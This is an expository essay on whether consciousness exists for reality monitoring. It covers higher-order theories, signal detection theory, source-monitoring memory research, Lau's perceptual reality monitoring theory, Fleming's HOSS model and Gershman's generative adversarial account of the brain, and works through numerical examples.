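# Is Consciousness for Checking What Is Real? Metacognitive and Reality-Monitoring Hypotheses

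## What does it mean to ask what consciousness is for?

Philosophers and neuroscientists who study consciousness are mostly interested in subjective experience, such as the look of a red dot, the sting of a cut or the sound of rain. To ask what consciousness is for is to ask what experience does for the animals that have it, as biologists routinely ask of other traits. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) complain in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that researchers have largely avoided this question. One family of answers starts from the fact that some activity in a perceptual system comes from noise, memory or imagination rather than from the world. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for distinguishing signals caused by the present world from those that arise within the system. It is one form of metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own mental processes. Some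 theorists suspect that conscious perception depends on reality monitoring, and that awareness evolved because it helps an animal know which of its signals to trust.

The question depends on what "consciousness" and "for" mean. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed that a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like for that creature to be in them. There is something it is like for a person to smell coffee, but presumably nothing it is like for a smoke alarm to detect smoke. The philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) called this phenomenal consciousness and distinguished it from access consciousness. Phillips's *In defense of a distinction* summarizes access consciousness as the availability of a state's content for reasoning, rational action and report. Block thinks that the two can occur separately, for example in very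 brief visual memories whose contents people experience without having access to them. Others reply that a state that could not influence behaviour could not be conscious, but Phillips notes that Block's claim is much weaker than the one they attack.

The distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness matters because, as Block found, earlier arguments about function confused the two. Patients with blindsight, who have lost part of their primary visual cortex, deny seeing anything in the affected part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there. They do not use this information spontaneously, and some researchers inferred that phenomenal consciousness serves to make information usable. But the patients lack both phenomenal and access consciousness of those stimuli, so Block objects that the inference wrongly credits experience with an obvious function of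 the machinery of access. Proposals that awareness evolved to guide belief or planning face the same challenge.

### Walking round a signboard

Perception can do a great deal without any experience that the perceiver can report. In early 2018, a Dutch team placed a signboard just over a metre high on a pavement in central Utrecht, where people would have to step round it. One observer noted when each walker moved aside. A few metres further on, a second researcher stopped the walkers with their backs to the board and asked them to describe what they had just passed. If they didn't mention the board, she asked about it directly and then, if necessary, had them turn round and look. Harms, van Dijken and colleagues (2019) report in *Walking Without Awareness* that 53.8% of the 234 participants were unaware of the board even then, though none of them had bumped into it.

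The walkers may have seen the board and forgotten it within seconds. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), whose earlier signboard study the Dutch team had adapted, raised this worry about their own results in *Failure to see money on a tree*. To address it, they clipped three one-dollar bills to a branch that hung at head height over a campus path, expecting that anyone who saw the money would do something about it. Only 70 of 396 people stopped to look or to take it, and 12 walked into the branch. This is weak evidence against forgetting, because a person can notice a dollar and keep walking. Many of those who ducked may also have been aware of the branch and missed only the bills.

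Even so, the signboard example illustrates fairly well what theorists of consciousness want to explain. The walkers' brains represented an obstacle at a certain place and steered their legs around it, but as far as the walkers could tell, they had no experience of seeing it.

### Awareness of one's own states

Higher-order theorists think those walkers lacked a higher-order representation of seeing the board. A first-order representation is an internal state that represents something in the world, such as a signboard or a red dot. A higher-order representation represents another internal state of the same system, such as the state of seeing a red dot. The walkers must have had a first-order representation of the board, or they would have collided with it. According to higher-order theory, they did not see it consciously because a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents itself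 as being in it. David Armstrong made a similar point in 1968 with the driver who "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* lists this case among the main motives for higher-order theory.

First-order theorists think the second layer is unnecessary. In Michael Tye's account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes, a percept is conscious when, among other things, its content is ready to directly affect beliefs and desires. A first-order theorist can then explain the signboard case by supposing that the walkers' percept reached the systems that control movement but not those that form beliefs.

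Higher-order theories rest on the transitivity principle, which holds that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, regard this as common sense, since nobody would call a pain conscious if the sufferer were wholly unaware of it. They add that the awareness must seem direct, because someone who learns from a trusted friend that they are jealous may believe it without the jealousy becoming conscious. It must also be awareness of oneself as being in the state, since sensing another person's pain does not make that pain conscious. The higher-order state need not itself be conscious, because if it had to be, it would require a further state about it, and so on without end. On most versions of the theory, we notice it only in introspection, when a third state represents it.

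Not everyone accepts the principle. Daniel Stoljar reads "what it is like" as meaning only that a state makes its subject feel a certain way. This doesn't imply that the subject is aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that unconscious anxiety can also affect how a person feels, so Stoljar's reading fails to separate conscious states from unconscious ones. Stoljar could answer that unconscious anxiety only alters mood and behavior, and that what the person feels is the altered mood. I think the exchange is closer to a stalemate than Weisberg and Rosenthal allow.

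Higher-order theorists also disagree about what the awareness consists of. Inner-sense theorists, from John Locke to Armstrong and William Lycan, hold that the mind scans its own first-order states. Higher-order thought theorists, most prominently David Rosenthal, hold that the subject has a thought with roughly the content "I am seeing red". They object that no organ does the scanning and that the scanning adds no sensory quality of its own. Lycan later gave up inner-sense theory because he came to think that attention to a first-order state is enough. The usual objection to higher-order thought theory is that it requires thoughts too sophisticated for infants and animals. Defenders answer that the thoughts arise automatically and mostly unconsciously, and that simple comparative concepts such as "lighter than" would be enough to represent many shades. Peter Carruthers thinks a first-order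 state need only be available to higher-order thought, without any such thought occurring. His critics reply that being disposed to become aware of something is not the same as being aware of it.

A higher-order representation, like any other, can be wrong. Suppose that a person's visual system represents green while her higher-order state represents her as seeing red. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept that for her it would be like seeing red, and that the same would hold if she were in no visual state at all. Critics object that the first-order state then no longer helps explain her experience, and that a state that does not exist can hardly be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears, and that appearances can mislead. As evidence they cite change blindness, in which people still seem to see an object's old feature although the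 visual system has registered the new one. The same dispute arises for any theory on which a monitor determines what people experience, because a monitor can misclassify noise as a percept.

### Two senses of "function"

Daniel Dennett thought that philosophers who ask how a state becomes conscious should also ask "then what happens?" An answer describes a function, but biologists use "function" in two ways. The selected-effect function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Its causal-role function is what it now contributes to the working of the organism.

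Most birds use their wing feathers for flight, which is also what selection shaped them for. Fitch and colleagues point out that the ostrich is an exception. Its ancestors flew, and selection shaped their wing feathers for flight, but the ostrich may use its own for display or for regulating its temperature. Some dinosaurs had feathers before any animal used them for powered flight, so flight was not the original function of feathers.

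Experiments on living people can give direct evidence about the causal roles of consciousness. If people learn or plan better about things they consciously see, awareness may play a part in learning and planning now. Concluding that awareness spread because of that benefit requires further argument about our ancestors and the alternatives open to them, since it may instead have spread as a by-product of some other trait. Irina Mikhalevich, whose paper appears in the collection that Fitch and colleagues introduce, considers it conceivable that either sensory experience or the felt goodness and badness of things is an adaptation and the other its by-product. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, argues that there may be several kinds of consciousness, each with its own function.

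Theorists disagree about what consciousness is for. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (Brown, Lau and LeDoux, 2019) sets out what consciousness does on each of the leading theories. Higher-order thought theorists assume little about its function, and Rosenthal denies that it has a significant one. Global workspace theorists hold that it shares and stabilises information across the brain. On Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), consciousness allows perceivers to form subjectively justified beliefs, roughly, beliefs they have reason to hold from their own point of view.

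### Evidence and the criterion

The signboard study relied on what people said, and a person who says "no, I didn't see a sign" may have had no experience of it, or one too faint to seem worth mentioning. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates how much information observers have from how readily they say yes.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a foggy night. Someone looks down the street, hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be a figure. Suppose that the brain combines all this into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. The number varies from one occasion to the next because the fog and the responses of neurons vary. When the street is empty, its values form a bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When somebody is coming, the curve has the same spread but a mean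 of 2. The curves overlap, so evidence of 1.3 could occur in either case. The observer therefore adopts a criterion and says that someone is there when the evidence exceeds it.

With the criterion at 1, the observer says "yes" on 84% of the occasions when a person is coming (hits) and on 16% of those when the street is empty (false alarms). These percentages are areas under the normal curve, and anyone can check them in NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards institute. Moving the criterion changes both rates:

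| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2 |

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the means of the two curves in units of their standard deviation, here (2 − 0)/1 = 2. It is the same in every row because the evidence does not change. Experimenters cannot observe the curves, but they can calculate d' from the answers as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For the last row this is 0 − (−2) = 2. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* describes two equally trained doctors who give different answers about the same scan because one fears missing a tumour and the other fears needless surgery.

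A high criterion can be the best choice. Landy shows that, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the observer does best to say "yes" when the evidence is more likely if someone is there than if nobody is, by a factor greater than the prior odds against anyone being there. With these curves, the factor at evidence x is e^(2x − 2). If a person comes on half of nights, the factor must exceed 1, so the best criterion is 1. If a person comes one night in ten, the factor must exceed 9, so the best criterion rises to about 2.1. The observer is then right on 93% of nights, compared with 84% for a criterion of 1, but misses more than half of the people who come.

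Walkers on a pavement may be in a similar position, and so may participants in experiments on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to report something conspicuous in front of them. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested about 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no, but 63.6% of these people then picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. In a later experiment, 71% of participants shown an extra object said they had noticed something, against a false-alarm rate of 7% among those shown none. These rates give a d' of about 2, much as on the foggy street, and a criterion about 0.45 above the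 midpoint between the curves. The figures describe the pooled group rather than any individual, because a surprise works only once per person.

Nartker and colleagues think that many supposedly blind participants may have been partly aware of the object and reluctant to say so. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because blindsight patients also guess well about things they deny seeing. The criterion a signal must meet may apply only when a person decides what to report, or it may apply earlier, in a mechanism that determines whether the signal becomes an experience at all.

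Lau's theory puts it at this earlier point, and Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space model (HOSS) treats awareness in a related way, as an inference that some perceptual content is present. The fit with higher-order theory is loose, because Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle, and Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that marking a state as real is enough to make the subject aware of being in it. Setting aside the differences between versions, the hypothesis is as follows.

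Brains generate some signals themselves, through noise, memory and imagination, while the world causes others. A monitoring mechanism tags the signals that reliably reflect the world at that moment. Conscious perception is this tagging, or results from it.

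## Why would a brain need to check whether its own signals are about the world?

A neuron that responds to faces also fires at times when no face is in view, so its firing alone is not enough to identify the cause. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, a chapter on Lau's theory, describes three causes inside the brain. One is noise, since face-selective neurons sometimes fire spontaneously as fast as they do in response to a face. Another is working memory, the brief storage of information for use in a task. When people memorise the objects in a scene and then see nothing for ten seconds, researchers can still work out from activity in visual areas what the objects were and where they stood, although the brain may store them in a changed form. The third is expectation, which can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus arrives. Someone whose beliefs followed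 all this activity would believe in faces and objects that are not there, so Michel concludes that similar neural signals must sometimes have different effects on belief.

A criterion like the one on the foggy street works well against noise, because noise is usually weaker than a real signal. Imagination is harder to handle. Suppose that imagining a person adds 1 to the evidence, whether or not anybody is coming. An observer who keeps the criterion at 1 now says "yes" 50% of the time when the street is empty, up from 16%. An observer who can tell that they are imagining can raise the criterion to 2, which brings false alarms back to 16% and hits back to 84%. The second observer does better because they know where some of the evidence came from, which they could not tell from its strength alone.

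### One system for seeing and imagining

The difficulty would disappear if people used different neural machinery for imagining and seeing. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that this would have a disadvantage, because imagination is useful when it draws on what people have learned through perception. In one of their examples, a person imagines turning a new couch to see whether it will fit through the front door. This is informative only because years of handling objects have taught the person how things look and move when turned. In another, a person wondering whether tea-jelly would taste good combines the flavour of tea with the consistency of jelly, then relies on associations learned from eating. Neither person should mistake what they imagined for something that has happened.

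A brain could keep a separate system for such simulations, but that system would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned, including the connections that lead from one state to the next. It would presumably also need updating whenever perception learned something new. Copying only the representation needed at the moment would take fewer resources, but the copy would lack those connections. Dijkstra and her co-authors compare it to a photograph of a video game, which records the state of play but cannot show what happens next, because the camera has no access to the game's underlying structure. The remaining option is to run the simulation in the perceptual system itself, which gives it up-to-date knowledge without storing a second copy. But the same activity can then come from seeing a couch in the doorway or from imagining one.

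A brain might also confuse imagination with perception but block the actions that would result. Most people believe their dreams are real while dreaming, but during the sleep stage with the most vivid dreams, temporary paralysis of most muscles keeps them from acting on what they dream. Blocking action would not work for someone planning a route while walking, who has to act on what they see and not on what they imagine. Simulation may have become worth having because it allowed planning over long distances.

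The argument for reusing the perceptual system is that it saves resources. Dijkstra and her co-authors accept that a separate system is possible in theory, and they do not estimate how many more resources it would need. Brain scans had long suggested that human brains do reuse the perceptual system. But scanners average over many neurons, so separate cells for seeing and imagining could lie side by side and look like a single population.

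In April 2026 Varun Wadia and colleagues published in *Science* recordings from individual neurons in 16 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures (Caltech, *Imagine That*, 2026). The team showed them 500 pictures of things such as animals, planes and musical instruments while recording from the ventral temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Each neuron there responded to a particular dimension along which objects vary, which the team worked out from the responses to the pictures. The patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. About 40% of the neurons became active again, and Wadia told Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that they did so "with roughly equal strength". Using the code learned from viewing, the researchers could predict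 which object a patient was imagining. Their mistakes tended to be close, such as a pot in place of a teacup, according to the Simons Foundation (2026), which funded part of the work.

This is good evidence for a shared code, so the firing of those cells alone doesn't settle whether the patient is seeing a teacup or imagining one. But more than half of the neurons stayed quiet during imagery, and another mechanism could in principle use their silence as a clue. The overlap also varies by region. In their review *Perceptual reality monitoring*, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) report that seeing and imagining overlap most in high-level visual areas like this one and less in the early areas that receive input from the eyes. The patients also recalled flat, static pictures, a simpler task than manoeuvring a couch.

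Perhaps, then, imagination uses only part of the perceptual system. A rough spatial model is enough to judge whether the couch fits, since its colour doesn't matter, and the brain could treat any activity with fine sensory detail as real. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea object that some simulations need the detail. After food poisoning, for example, it helps to avoid foods that look or taste like the one responsible, and a label such as "seafood" is too general for that. People may also imagine the couch in colour even though the task doesn't require it.

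### Judging where a memory came from

Psychologists studying memory met a version of this problem decades earlier. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Marcia Johnson describes how she and John Bransford had people listen to short stories. In one, a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners later tended to "recognise" the statement that the spy had burned the document, although the fire may not have been lit and the spy may only have wanted to hide it. Johnson asks in *Reality Monitoring* what keeps people from drifting into complete fabrication if they add so much to what they hear. She and Carol Raye called the processes that prevent this "reality monitoring" and published a model of them in 1981.

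In the Johnson–Raye model, memories of perceived events on average contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People use these differences to judge where a memory came from. Since the differences hold only on average, people should make more mistakes when an imagined event resembles a perceived one.

Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested this prediction with 24 students. Each student heard an assistant say some words and imagined hearing others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the voice of a second assistant, and a third in the voice of the assistant who was speaking. A few minutes later, in a surprise test, the students had to say whether each word was heard, imagined or new.

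| Voice in which students imagined words | Origin correct, among words they recognised | Imagined words called heard | Heard words called imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 89% | 12% | 7% |
| A second assistant's | 78% | 17% | 12% |
| The speaker's | 62% | 44% | 12% |

Guessing between the two origins would give about 50%. The groups had only seven to nine members each, but a second experiment gave a similar result. In that experiment, 15 women heard the voice on tape and were 75% correct when they imagined words in their own voice and 64% correct when they imagined them in the speaker's. In the first experiment, imagining in the speaker's voice mainly led students to mistake imagined words for heard ones, and had little effect on how often they mistook heard words for imagined ones.

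Johnson and others later extended the model into the source-monitoring framework, which covers all judgements about where a memory came from, including whether a story came from a friend or a newspaper. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, explain its central claim that memories carry no source label, so people have to infer the source from a memory's features. If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, they will probably conclude that it came from the radio. People usually make these inferences quickly and automatically, but they can also reason about them. They may doubt a memory when someone else who was present recalls things differently, or trust it more after finding an old train ticket that supports it.

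In their own experiment, Garrison and her colleagues gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for participants to imagine. Participants later confused imagined and presented words more often when they had heard the pairs through headphones than when they had read them on a screen, presumably because inner speech is more like hearing than like reading. As in the earlier study, they mistook imagined words for presented ones more often than the reverse. If the framework is right, one reason may be that people require too little sensory detail before accepting a memory as real.

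### The same judgement in the present

The students in these experiments were judging memories. A perceiver has to determine the source of a signal while it is still present, and a mistake leads to something like a hallucination instead of a false memory. People can also test a current experience, but not a remembered one, by reaching out or looking again. A theory of consciousness based on reality monitoring requires that the brain monitor current signals, so the memory research supports such a theory only if the two kinds of monitoring share some mechanisms.

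Jon Simons, Jane Garrison and Johnson treat the link between hallucination and memory for sources as an assumption and look for evidence in schizophrenia. *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring* surveyed 20 studies, with 700 patients, that tested memory for the origin of information, and 19 found that patients did worse than controls. Many patients have other memory problems too, and only four studies found poor reality monitoring alongside normal recognition of the items themselves. Five studies are more telling because they compared patients who hallucinate with patients who do not. All five found that those who hallucinate were more likely to judge things they had produced themselves as having come from outside. The evidence is less clear for people who hear voices but have no psychiatric diagnosis. One study found the same tendency in healthy people prone to hallucinations, but two later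 ones did not. Simons and his co-authors suggest that hallucinations may have more than one cause. The evidence makes it plausible that hallucination and memory for sources share some machinery in schizophrenia, but people can apparently hallucinate while their memory for sources is intact.

People can also correct a memory by reasoning in a way that does not work for perception. Someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug may know that it is causing the patterns on the wall and still see them as if they were there. In lucid dreams, people realise they are dreaming while the dream goes on. In both cases the experience continues despite the person's explicit judgement, so if monitoring makes experiences seem real, it must be a different and more automatic process than the reasoning that leads someone to trust a memory because of a train ticket.

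Such a process would need cues, and the 2022 review by Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming discusses the candidates, several of them from memory research. The most obvious is how strong and detailed a signal is. Signals from the eyes strongly drive the neurons they reach. Imagery starts in high-level areas and travels back towards the early ones, mostly over connections that only adjust existing activity. High-level areas also represent the visual field more coarsely, which limits how sharp a mental image can be. Imagery is therefore usually fainter than perception, but people with extremely vivid imagery, known as hyperphantasia, still recognise it as imagery. People also usually recognise a faint light as real, though in some experiments they have mistaken weak real stimuli for their own imagination.

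Voluntary control is another candidate. People can change the colour of an imagined couch at will, but not that of a real one. Yet mental images often arise involuntarily, as in mind-wandering or the intrusive memories of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and people usually still know that these images come from within. People also control much of what they perceive by moving their eyes or shifting their attention.

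Predictability could suggest either that a signal is self-generated or that it is real. A brain generates its own images, so it should be able to predict them better than outside events, and some researchers have proposed that highly predictable activity seems self-generated. But the world is also predictable, since objects move smoothly, obey physics and rarely appear from nowhere, whereas a train of thought can jump abruptly between topics. On this reasoning, surprising signals should seem unreal. Dijkstra and colleagues give the example of a polar bear suddenly appearing in the living room. Most people would doubt their eyes, but they would still have reason to hide, because surprise alone doesn't settle whether the bear is real.

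Eye movements could help a brain tell real objects from shadows inside the eye, but they help less in telling perception from imagination. When the eyes move, the image of a real object shifts across the retina, while the shadow of a blood vessel inside the eye stays in the same place on it, so a brain could discount whatever doesn't shift. However, people often move their eyes in characteristic ways when they picture something, and the brain updates the position of remembered items after an eye movement much as it does for visible ones. Unless the monitoring process has direct access to the retina, seeing and imagining can give it similar signals.

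Combining weak cues can improve accuracy. Suppose each of two cues, used alone, separates perceived from imagined signals with a d' of 1.5. If the two kinds of signal are equally common, an ideal observer with one cue is right 77% of the time. If the cues vary independently, combining them gives the observer a d' of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, and the observer is right 86% of the time. The gain is smaller if the cues tend to fail together, as they would for an intrusive memory that is both involuntary and unusually vivid.

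## How would such a monitor work, step by step?

After combining several weak cues into one estimate, a brain still has to use that estimate to change what the person believes. Lau's PRM describes what the monitor receives and what it sends on. Fleming's HOSS gives a calculation the brain could use to infer that something is there. The psychologist Samuel Gershman, drawing on machine learning, describes how a brain could learn to tell signals from the outside world apart from those it generates itself.

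### A pointer and a verdict

PRM calls the monitor a discriminator, and Michel's chapter describes it in the most detail. Many signals never reach it, either because they are too weak or too brief or because they have no route to it, like the activity of the retinal cells that feed the optic nerve. The discriminator's function is to stop the internal signals that do reach it, such as noise and memories, from affecting belief and behaviour the way external signals should.

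The monitor's main cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current activity stands out from the usual background. For example, if a group of neurons fires 30 times a second and its background rate averages 10, with a standard deviation of 5, the activity is four standard deviations above the background, and noise would almost never produce it. If the background averages 25 with the same standard deviation, noise alone would reach 30 about 16% of the time. The monitor therefore needs to estimate the noise as well as the signal. Michel doubts that it could track the exact noise throughout the perceptual system, and suggests that it relies on assumptions about what is normal. If those assumptions were wrong, its errors would be systematic, which is how Lau explains blindsight. The monitor also uses voluntary control and predictability as cues.

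Michel's main hypothesis is that the monitor's output has two parts, a pointer and an assessment of how reliably the signal it points to represents the present world. In computing, a pointer holds the address of some information instead of the information itself. If a computer keeps today's date at address 100, a program can store "100" and look up the date when it needs it. Similarly, if activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor's output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated".

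A copy of the signal would have to repeat the dot's shade, shape and position. To copy whatever a person might see, the discriminator would need a second set of neurons as versatile as the visual areas. The need for so many extra neurons is also an argument against a separate system for imagination. A copy could also go out of date or disagree with the original. A pointer stays short however detailed the scene is, and a system that needs the detail can follow the pointer to the visual areas. Lau places the discriminator in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. If it uses pointers, recordings there should show whether a person is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily which stimulus it is.

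The discriminator's output is a higher-order representation, but it does not describe the dot or its colour. PRM therefore avoids the case in which the visual system represents green but the higher-order state represents red. The person would see green. The discriminator could still make mistakes by classifying noise as reliable or by pointing to the wrong address.

When the systems that form beliefs receive a pointer with a favourable verdict, they follow it, and the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot. Like a headache, this disposition can't be reasoned away, and it persists even if someone trustworthy has said that there is no dot. This would explain why people go on seeing patterns on a wall even when they know a drug is causing them. Without a pointer, the visual system may still represent the dot and use that representation to guide behaviour, but the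 person is unaware of seeing the dot and has no tendency to believe it is there. Michel concludes that the person then sees the dot unconsciously or not at all.

Michel also points to cases in which people stop seeing something that is still in front of them. With a tiny projector on a contact lens, researchers can hold an image on the same part of the retina however the eye moves, and the image usually fades. A monitor that discounted whatever stays still on the retina would have this effect. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears when a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. Joshua New and Brian Scholl think the visual system treats the disc like a damaged spot on the retina, because the disc stays still while everything else moves. Both effects fit PRM, but a filter early in vision that deleted such signals before they reached any monitor would explain them equally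 well.

Imagination is harder to explain. People consciously picture a couch without believing that it is there, so a monitor that labels activity only "reliable" or "not reliable" has no label for imagery, which falls between seeing and unconscious processing. Phillips and Brown, in *In Consciousness We Trust*, a review of Lau's 2022 book of the same name, observe that the monitor must also mark some activity as memory and some as imagination. They ask whether one system makes all these decisions or several systems repeat a similar computation. A defender of PRM could say that a mental image does slightly incline people to believe it, but that other knowledge immediately overrides this. If so, people should sometimes mistake their mental images for things they are seeing.

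### Something or nothing

Phillips and Brown also complain that Lau says little about how the discriminator computes its verdict. Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as Inference in a Higher-Order State Space*, works out a calculation for a related judgement, whether there is anything to see at all. His model describes how causes produce evidence, in three layers:

```
PRESENCE     absent              present
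                |              /    |    \
CONTENT      nothing      person   dog   bicycle ...
                |              \    |    /
EVIDENCE     weak activity      stronger activity, with a
                                pattern typical of the content
```

The causes run downwards. If nothing is present, the only possible content is "nothing", and the evidence tends to be weak. If something is present, it could be any of many things, each with its typical pattern of activity. The brain has access only to the evidence and must infer the layers above it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that something is present is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if something is there, averaged over all the things it might be:

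P(present | evidence) ∝ P(present) × Σ P(content | present) × P(evidence | content)

The simplest case has only one possible content, as on the foggy street, where the two curves had means of 0 and 2. Suppose the evidence is now 1.5, where the "present" curve has a height of 0.352 and the "absent" curve a height of 0.130. If someone is there on half of all nights, the probability that someone is there now is 0.352/(0.352 + 0.130), or 73%. If someone is there on one night in ten, the probability is (0.1 × 0.352)/(0.1 × 0.352 + 0.9 × 0.130), or 23%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but with a threshold of 50% the observer would report seeing someone only in the first.

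When there is more than one possible content, the model separates detecting that something is there from identifying what it is. Fleming's simulations use two patterns of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, and a detector for each. Suppose the left and right detectors average 0 and 0 when there is no pattern, 2 and 0 for a left tilt, and 0 and 2 for a right tilt, again with a standard deviation of 1. A pattern appears half the time, and the two tilts are equally common.

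| Left detector | Right detector | Probability that a pattern is present | Probability of a left tilt, if one is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 79% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 17% | 88% |

In the second row the observer is fairly sure of seeing something but cannot tell which way it tilts. In the third row the observer would deny seeing anything, yet would do well if forced to guess the tilt. The participants who missed the red line and then picked the correct side could have been in this position. A model with a single layer, in which "nothing" is one more category alongside "left" and "right", can produce the same pattern. HOSS instead assigns the decision about presence to a separate, more abstract layer, so damage to that layer could remove awareness and leave discrimination intact.

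The layers also make presence and absence asymmetric. Seeing a circle is quite different from seeing a square, but failing to see a circle is much like failing to see a square. Suppose nothing is there half the time, and one of eight equally likely objects is there the other half, so each object has a prior probability of one in sixteen. In the content layer, an observer who becomes certain that nothing is there gains one bit of information, as much as from learning the result of a coin toss. An observer who becomes certain that one of the objects, a dog, is there gains four bits. In the presence layer, both observers gain one bit, because "present" and "absent" were equally likely.

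Fleming uses this difference to explain a well-known brain-imaging result. Experimenters can make a word invisible by quickly following it with another pattern, a technique called masking. When people see the word, activity rises sharply across the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Global workspace theorists call this ignition and interpret it as the brain broadcasting the word. On Fleming's account, "seen" trials produce more activity because the brain revises its beliefs about content much more than it does on "unseen" trials. In his simulations, the gap between seen and unseen trials widened as the interval before the mask grew.

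Both accounts predict ignition, but they differ on trials where people correctly decide that nothing was there. Global workspace theory predicts little prefrontal activity, since there is nothing to broadcast. HOSS predicts that, somewhere near the top of the hierarchy, deciding "absent" is as active a process as deciding "present". Fleming cites an experiment in which Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. The monkeys learned which response meant "yes" only after the display, so they could not prepare a movement. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons signalled "present" and "absent" with similar strength and timing, and they followed the monkey's decision even when it was wrong. This supports HOSS as an account of how monkeys decide what to report, but it is weaker evidence about awareness, because a monkey trained to report absence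 has to remember that decision until it can respond.

Fleming offers HOSS mainly as a model of how people come to say "I am aware of X", and treats the idea that awareness itself depends on the same inference as a further hypothesis. He also describes a hypothetical case that the basic model does not cover. A person sits in a dark room, listening for a tone that means there may have been a faint flash, and activity in their early visual areas is identical whether their eyes are open or shut. With their eyes shut, they can be sure that they saw nothing, but not that there was no flash. Fleming therefore suggests that the awareness state may need a second dimension, for whether anything could be seen at that moment.

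### Learning from a contest

Neither PRM nor HOSS explains where the brain gets its knowledge of what real signals look like. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) starts from that problem. Many theorists think the brain learns a generative model of the world and perceives by using it to infer the likely causes of its sensory data. Exact inference is hard in a realistic model, because the probability of one interpretation depends on how well every other interpretation explains the data. One approximate method draws many random samples, which can be very slow. Another substitutes a simpler probability distribution for the true one, which usually introduces errors.

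Generative adversarial networks, which engineers first used to produce realistic images, avoid calculating these probabilities. One network, the generator, produces artificial samples. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and artificial samples and gives each a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that sample x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the following quantity as large as possible, and the generator to make it as small as possible:

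V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

The discriminator raises V by scoring real samples near 1 and generated samples near 0. The generator lowers V by producing samples that the discriminator scores highly.

Suppose that the generator stays fixed for a while and the discriminator learns as well as it can. Let p_data(x) be the probability of sample x among real data and p_generated(x) its probability among generated data. The contribution of x to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_generated(x) log(1 − D(x)). This is greatest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero, that is, where p_data(x)/D(x) = p_generated(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

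D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generated(x))

The best possible discriminator gives 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. The calculation is the same as on the foggy street at even odds, with "generated" in place of "absent". The generator can improve by producing that image more often, which lowers the value. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, the two probabilities are equal for every sample, so D(x) is one half everywhere and even the best discriminator performs at chance.

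Gershman applies this scheme to pairs, each made up of sensory data and an interpretation. In one kind of pair, the data are real and the brain has inferred the interpretation. In the other, the brain starts from an interpretation and simulates data to match it. He suggests that the pathways from the eyes into the brain do the inferring, those running back do the simulating, and an area in the middle of the anterior prefrontal cortex serves as the discriminator. People use this area when they judge whether they saw an object or only imagined it.

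The contest helps learning because the generator needs only a signal of how convincing its samples are. It never has to calculate how probable a scene is, so it can be far more complex than a model whose probabilities the brain must work out. The contest also trains a fast route from data to interpretation, so the brain does not need a new search each time it sees something. Imagination also contributes to learning, since simulated scenes are half of the training material. If the discriminator were impaired, the brain would learn from imagined events as if they had happened, and its model of the world would become less realistic. Gershman proposes testing this prediction by studying how people with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage learn statistical regularities.

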